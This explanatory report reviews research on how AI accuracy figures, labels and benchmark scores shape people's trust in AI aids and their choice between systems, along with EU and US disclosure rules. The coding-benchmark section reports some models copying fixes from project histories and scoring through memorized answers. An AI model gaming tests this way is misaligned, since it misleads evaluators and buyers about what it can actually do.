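Before each block, half the participants learned which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect. They trusted the aid more than the uninformed group did. The uninformed group reported mines more readily at the setting where the aid also reported them more readily, whereas the informed group behaved much the same at both settings.

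Knocton and colleagues see this steadiness as an improvement, because the number of mines hadn't changed. But at the high setting, an ideal user would have taken alarms less seriously and "no mine" results more seriously. These adjustments could cancel out in the total number of mines reported, so a steady total doesn't show whether people made them.

Information about false alarms did not make people better at finding mines. On average, participants judged 81% or 82% of the images correctly with the aid and 84% in their second block without it. If their errors were independent of the aid's, someone who combined their own judgments with the aid's well could have reached about 90%.

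The rise in trust is harder to interpret because the instructions misstated the false alarm rate. Informed participants were told to expect false alarms on 12% or 24% of trials, but those were percentages of the images without mines. The true figures over all trials were 6% and 12%. Informed participants may have trusted the aid more because it did better than they expected, or because they took any figure as an endorsement, as Lai and Tan's participants apparently did.

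Real mines are also much rarer. If one image in 100 contained a mine, only about 6% of alarms would be right at the low setting and 4% at the high one. Operators who get so many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms (the cry-wolf effect). Knocton and colleagues suggest telling participants in future experiments what share of alarms are right, since operators seem to respond to that.

### Checking a reliable aid less

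Zhang and colleagues describe research by Wickens and Dixon which suggests that an aid less than 70% to 75% reliable can be worse than having no aid. This threshold can't be fixed, because it must depend on how well people perform without the aid.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles, and its information was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. After each mission, everyone learned whether the aid had been right. Some participants also saw how the aid had calculated its scores, including which hazards it had considered.

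Without this extra detail, people with the less reliable aid rejected more of its correct advice than people with the 90% reliable aid did. The detail removed that difference, but people with the 90% reliable aid were still more likely to accept its wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a reliable aid less, and the detail can't help them if they don't look at it. Checking less can be sensible because it saves time, and people with the 90% reliable aid made faster and more accurate decisions overall.

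Showing an aid's confidence in each recommendation doesn't necessarily help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, it did not improve people's decisions or speed. Earlier experiments found that alarms showing different degrees of likelihood helped, but participants in those experiments were also doing a second task. Busy operators have less time to check advice, so they may need this information more.

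Operators who use a system for years may care less about its overall reliability. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched experienced British railway signalers work with automation that sets routes for trains. The signalers' trust depended most on understanding the automation, whereas laboratory studies had consistently found that reliability and competence mattered most.

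This may be partly because a system that controls trains has to be very reliable, so reliability couldn't explain much of the difference between one signaler's trust and another's. But the signalers also needed to understand the automation to do their job. They overrode it on particular stretches of track or set a route before it could, and rarely switched it off. Because it didn't show which route it would choose next, they had to know from experience where it was likely to make a poor decision. An accuracy figure for the whole railway would have done little to help them predict this.

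### Radiologists who knew the system was good

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists detailed information about an AI system before they read chest X-rays. The radiologists learned how the system had been developed, how well it detected various conditions and how it compared with radiologists in earlier research. They also saw its results for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test. In the experiment, the system gave a probability for each condition.

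The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the system's, but their diagnoses did not improve on average. Patients' clinical histories, which the system couldn't use, did help. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

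Benefits and harms cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the system when it gave a condition a very low probability and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when they were unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident, and usually right, that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists made two mistakes together. They gave the system too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they counted some evidence twice, as in Amin and colleagues' model, because the system's answer came from the same X-ray. In simplified form, the researchers' model of how a radiologist revises her opinion is:

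new odds = own odds × (strength of the AI evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the system gives that answer for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. An ideal radiologist has a *b* of 1 and counts only the information the system adds to her own reading.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 25% chance of pneumonia (odds of 1 to 3), and the system's answer is four times as common among patients who have it as among those who don't. If that answer is entirely new evidence, her odds should rise to 4 to 3, or 57%. If it reflects only a faint shadow she has already considered, she should stay at 25%. With a *b* of 0.5, she only doubles her odds and arrives at 40%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

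Better information about the system's accuracy might correct the first mistake but wouldn't correct the second, double counting, because an accuracy figure doesn't show how much of the evidence the radiologist has already counted. According to the researchers' analysis, double counting is the only one of the two mistakes that can make the system's help harmful. They recommend leaving most cases to either the radiologist or the system unless radiologists can learn to combine the system's assessments with their own.

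Every radiologist in the experiment got the performance information, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. But it clearly wasn't enough to make them follow the system as closely as its accuracy justified. Like the lay users in the speed-dating and lie-detection experiments, they moved only part of the way toward the answers of a system that was usually better than they were. Only 16% of those surveyed afterward thought the system was inaccurate, so they hadn't simply dismissed it.

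*Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* similarly concludes that cardiologists tended to trust their own experience when a model disagreed with them. Knowing that the model was more accurate may not have been enough to change their minds.

Descriptions of a system may also sway doctors less than they sway patients. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, surveyed 420 American doctors about an imaginary AI tool that helped them decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant or refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. Doctors who read more about the tool were no more confident in it and made much the same decisions as those who read less. In an earlier study by the same team, slightly more detail had made patients more comfortable with such a tool. But the survey of doctors varied the amount of information in general, not an error rate,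 and the 420 doctors were a small fraction of the 10,000 the researchers had sampled.

### What experience protects against

Experts defer to AI advice less often than beginners do. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), which tested an AI system for eye disease, trainees changed 75% of the preliminary decisions that disagreed with the system's top prediction, while experts changed 43%. This difference makes sense if experts are right more often, but it doesn't show that the advice they rejected was wrong.

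In a small experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read brain scans with and without an AI system that sometimes marked aneurysms that weren't there. When the scans had these false marks, inexperienced doctors rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the system, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced doctors rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable either way.

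When experts agree with one another, they can also be very good at recognizing an AI system's errors. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the tool, and the radiologists were right in 76. A single radiologist would presumably do less well, but lay users who rejected AI advice rarely came close to this success rate.

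Experience seems to protect people less when the system fails to raise an alarm. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment by Taib and colleagues with 60 mammograms, including 14 cancers the AI system had missed. Radiologists working alone typically detected 71% of these cancers, but those using the system detected 39%. Eye tracking suggested those using it searched the images less thoroughly. On 14 mammograms with false alarms, radiologists using the system correctly cleared 39%, compared with 21% for those working alone.

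An expert can examine the place a false alarm marks and dismiss it, but an "all clear" gives her nothing specific to check. In ordinary screening, an "all clear" is also nearly always right. Telling radiologists how seldom the system misses a cancer might therefore make them search even less, although nobody appears to have tested this. The problem would also arise less often in practice than in the experiment, because a real screening program would contain far fewer cancers that the system had missed.

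Test sets of this kind can change radiologists' judgment too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a study in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had flagged 34% of these mammograms. In the study, other radiologists flagged 59% without AI and 46% with it. The AI system came from a setting where cancer was rare, and it seems to have made them more cautious about flagging mammograms. With AI, their accuracy rose from 75% to 81%, close to the system's own 82%, but they also missed 23 more cancers.

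In other ways, professionals respond to AI much as laypeople do. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors and laypeople alike deferred more to an AI system if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. The primary care doctors with the X-ray tool gained confidence in it when it agreed with their own readings, much as Lu and Yin's participants did with speed dates. General training in AI doesn't fully protect doctors from bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors in its advice reasoned worse than those whose version had none.

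### Error rates and blame

Professionals also have to consider how a decision will look later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave six radiologists 90 chest X-rays with AI results, some deliberately wrong, and varied whether they told the radiologists that those results would stay on file. Wrong results misled the radiologists even when the images weren't especially ambiguous. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), two of the researchers suggest that fear may be one reason, since a radiologist may be right to overrule the system 100 times and still have the one time she is wrong recorded in the patient's file.

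Disclosing an AI system's error rates can reduce how much jurors blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes two experiments, with 652 and 682 mock jurors, about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. Some jurors read that the AI system had also missed the abnormality and that 1% of its "all clear" results were wrong. Others read that the system had found the abnormality but that 50% of its alarms were false.

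Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the brain-bleed case, half the jurors sided with the patient when the system had also missed the bleed, but only a third did if they knew the 1% figure. Jurors who knew the system's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein suggests that people who don't know the error rate imagine AI to be more accurate than it is.

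Radiologists might feel freer to overrule a doubtful alarm if they knew that jurors would see the system's false discovery and false omission rates, but the experiments tested jurors' verdicts, not diagnoses. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists feedback about a system's performance, explanations and confidence scores among the things that influenced whether clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. To isolate the effect of the error rates, researchers would need to show them to one group of radiologists, withhold them from another, and have both groups read the same images. The images should include cancers the system had missed, because a reassuring figure could do the most harm in those cases.

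## Do published accuracy figures help people choose between AI systems?

Suppose the recruiter's firm is choosing between three screening models whose vendors publish accuracy figures of 90%, 87% and 84%. The firm can't try each model for a year, so it has to rely mostly on these figures. The figures don't need to be as accurate for choosing a model as for deciding how far to rely on it. If all three are ten points too high, the recruiter may trust the chosen model too much, but the firm will still have bought the best one. It will choose wrongly only if some vendors exaggerate more than others, for example because they tested their models on easier applicants.

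### A market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a good screening model is worth $9,000 a year to a firm and a poor one $1,500. If three models in ten are poor and firms can't tell which, a model is worth $6,750 to them on average, and they won't pay more than that. If six in ten are poor, the limit falls to $4,500. A vendor who needs $5,000 a year to maintain a good model then has to leave the market, which makes the average model worse and lowers the limit again. An accuracy figure could stop this decline by letting good vendors prove their quality, but only if poor vendors can't publish the same figure.

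Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, simulated such a market. They gave 330 people 30 cases each: ten photographs of skin that might show cancer, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews that might be fake. For each case, participants decided for themselves or handed the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right, and earned about ten cents if it was.

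Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Of the ten systems, three, six or nine were poor, depending on the group. New systems replaced the old ones after every case, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names (no disclosure). Others also saw an accuracy label of roughly 65% or 90% (partial disclosure). Participants knew that all the good systems and a third of the poor ones had the 90% label. A poor system with that label represents a product that does well on a public test but badly on its customers' cases. Another 30 people, who faced nine poor systems, also saw whether each system had been trained on high-quality data, which identified the good system with certainty (full disclosure).

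The table shows how often a delegated decision would be right, calculated from these numbers.

| Poor systems out of ten | Any system, at random | A system labeled 90%, at random | A system known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. Someone with that accuracy should delegate every decision if only three systems are poor. With six poor systems, they should delegate only if they can see the labels, and with nine, only if there is full disclosure.

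The labels did not significantly change how often people delegated. With and without labels combined, participants delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They were right to delegate less as the number of poor systems rose, but they cut back far too little. Participants without labels overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates didn't improve significantly over the 30 cases, although they learned the outcome of every case.

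The labels did change which systems people chose. People without labels picked poor systems about as often as chance would predict. People with labels picked them much less often and got more answers right, about 1.2 more in every ten when three systems were poor and 0.8 more when six were. With six poor systems, they did almost as well as people without labels did with three.

When nine systems were poor, the gain was only about 0.3 answers in ten, which could be due to chance. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people found the labels harder to use when more of them were ambiguous. But the labels were also less useful, because three of the four systems labeled 90% were poor. Even someone who used the labels perfectly would have picked a poor system 75% of the time, compared with 90% for someone choosing at random. Erlei and colleagues report that participants picked poor systems at a rate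 55 points above the ideal, but that ideal can't be perfect use of the labels, because the participants' rate would then be above 100%.

With full disclosure, people almost never chose a poor system, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins each, the value of almost five correct answers out of 30, or around 20% of what they would have earned by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems. If they were overconfident, they remained so despite learning whether they were right each time they decided for themselves. Having to delegate before seeing the system's answer may also have discouraged some of them.

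The results make sense if people find it easier to compare two systems than to compare a system with themselves. Someone can choose between a system labeled 65% and one labeled 90% without knowing her own accuracy, but she needs to know it to decide whether to delegate at all, and the label doesn't include it. A published figure may therefore be more useful to the person who buys an AI system than to the person who later decides whether to follow it.

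However, choosing was easier in the experiment than it usually is. Participants knew exactly how often the labels were misleading, and researchers rather than sellers decided which systems got a high label. Prices were also fixed, so the experiment couldn't show whether labels keep good vendors in business.

### Whose work does the score describe?

People who choose between general-purpose models usually compare their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A benchmark score is a track record on those tasks, so people have to judge how closely the tasks resemble their own work.

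Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A single model's overall score can also change by as much as the two points that separate these models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1's overall score as 166.

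Epoch also tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, so the two models were about equally good on these tasks, as they were on the index.

A month later, the index and Epoch's own tasks gave different results. The next versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, again roughly tied on the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points behind Fable. A firm with work like Epoch's would have missed this difference if it had looked only at the index. However, the October test had just 11 tasks, so a few of them can account for most of the gap.

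A ranking based on another set of tasks has a different winner, and both rankings can be right because they cover different work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but they called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

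A buyer also needs to know what a percentage measures. The 65% in Epoch's October test was the share of items on a grading checklist that the models' work satisfied. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it, so they could have published the same results as "no tasks completed". In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who reads 65% as "does two thirds of the job" won't expect to check for such mistakes.

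The recruiter's firm could avoid the problem by testing the vendors' models on its own past applicants, at least those it interviewed, but it would need a fair number of them. Suppose one model is right 85% of the time and another 80%, and their errors are independent. The worse model would tie or win about 30% of the time with 50 applicants and about 10% of the time with 200.

### How a coding benchmark lost its value

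Few firms run such tests, and many rely on well-known benchmarks. The best-known coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. Each problem gives a model a bug report and the code of an open-source project, and hidden tests then check the model's repair. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older one and keeping 500. By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company then stopped reporting scores on it.

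OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the report. If no model could pass these 82 problems without luck or inside knowledge, programming skill alone could earn a score of at most about 84%, which leaves little room to improve on 80.9%.

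Faults like these lower every model's score, so they don't necessarily distort a comparison. Memorized answers are a bigger problem, because one model may have memorized more than another. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

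The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that nobody could guess, a model that has memorized the original repair passes, while a model that is better at programming but has never seen the repair fails. A firm that chose its coding tool by these scores may have picked a model for what it had memorized rather than how well it programs.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and in July 2026, less than five months after recommending it, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some tests were too strict and others let incomplete repairs pass, so it is hard to tell whether 80.3% is too low or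 too high. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, since it sells some of the models that benchmarks rank. But it published detailed examples of the faults, and its findings about SWE-Bench Pro also undermined its own advice. The problem extends beyond coding benchmarks and OpenAI's audits. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had just reviewed eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed. Epoch couldn't judge the other four because too little information about them had been published.

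Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that publishers of such rankings follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include any audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems. The second score would be the most useful to buyers, because if a model leads on the full benchmark but not on the cleaner subset, its lead probably comes from faulty tests or memorized answers.

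### What providers choose to publish

Even a sound benchmark can mislead if providers publish only their best results. Suppose a vendor tests a model that is 75% accurate on ten different sets of 100 applicants. The best of the ten scores will be about 82% on average, just by luck. If the vendor publishes that score and a rival reports an overall accuracy of 78%, a firm choosing between them will probably buy the worse model, although both figures are true.

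Providers can also choose how to run a test. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in which Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models. On published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at coding tasks that take many steps, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie doubts this because companies publish such scores with very little information about the prompts, the tools the model could use or the software that ran it. The software company MindStudio makes a similar complaint about a chart from the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The chart showed Astra's score of 99.9%, achieved with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, next to older models' scores from tests run under less favorable conditions.

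How a tester handles refused questions can greatly change a model's score. Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions because of Anthropic's safety policies. When the testing company Vals AI ran its benchmarks, it passed those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, using a fallback option that Anthropic offers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 then scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions and came second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Its average over all the benchmarks hardly changed (75.14% against 74.92%), so a reader who saw only the average would miss the difference. The higher science score is relevant only to a laboratory that has switched on the fallback.

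In theory, competition should end selective reporting through a process economists call unraveling, but Erlei and colleagues note that this is often incomplete in practice. If buyers can check a claim and publishing is free, the best vendor will publish its score to stand out. The second-best will then publish so that nobody mistakes it for something worse, and so on, until only the worst vendor has a reason to keep quiet. With food, however, makers of healthy products tend to publish nutrition facts and makers of unhealthy ones often don't. Mandatory labels have changed what people buy, but mandatory figures can also cause problems. Public report cards for health care led some providers to select patients with the scores in mind, much as an AI vendor might pick easy test cases.

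The simulated market illustrates how much selective reporting could reduce users' accuracy. When six of the ten systems were poor and two of those six had a high label, a person who picked at random among the highly labeled systems would be right 65% of the time. If the vendors of two more poor systems had found a test on which they scored high, she would be right only 52.5% of the time, slightly less than the 55% she could manage alone. The market would then not be worth using, even though every good system would still have an accurate label.

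### What the law requires

Laws can require vendors to publish figures they would prefer to hide. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. General coding assistance isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties wouldn't normally cover the benchmark scores that companies use to sell coding assistants.

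Under the Act, these duties were originally due to begin for hiring software on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Employers should therefore check the current start date before expecting vendors to declare anything.

The United States has no equivalent duty for high-risk AI in general, but some of its health rules are similar. Most makers of medical devices that use AI get permission to sell them by showing the Food and Drug Administration that the device is similar to one already on the market. If the application relies on performance tests, a public summary has to describe them. Under a separate federal rule from January 2024, developers that supply a predictive tool with certified electronic health record software have to let users see how valid and fair the tool's predictions were in testing. The health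 department proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025, so it may no longer apply.

The European duties include several things that the experiments suggest people need. A provider that has to say which accuracy measures it used may report false alarms and misses separately, which clinicians have asked for. A recruiter who knows which circumstances reduce a model's accuracy can watch for them, and figures for particular groups can show weaknesses that an overall average hides. This information is much more useful for choosing a system than the notice required by Article 50, which tells people that they are dealing with an AI system.

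But the declaration goes in the instructions, which the buyer may read but the recruiter may never open. Erlei and colleagues recommend showing such information next to the decision, in a short standard format that vendors can't easily manipulate. Articles 13 and 15 also don't require anyone to tell the recruiter how accurate she is or how the model has done on her own applicants, although both kinds of information affected how much people relied on the model in the speed-dating experiments.

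The two articles also don't require vendors to use the same test. Two vendors can each declare 90% accuracy after testing on different applicants, and a firm that compares their figures will learn little about which model is better. Article 15 calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually solve this. But the company that created SWE-bench Verified abandoned it after only 18 months, so someone would have to keep auditing an official benchmark and replace it once the answers had entered the training data of vendors' models.
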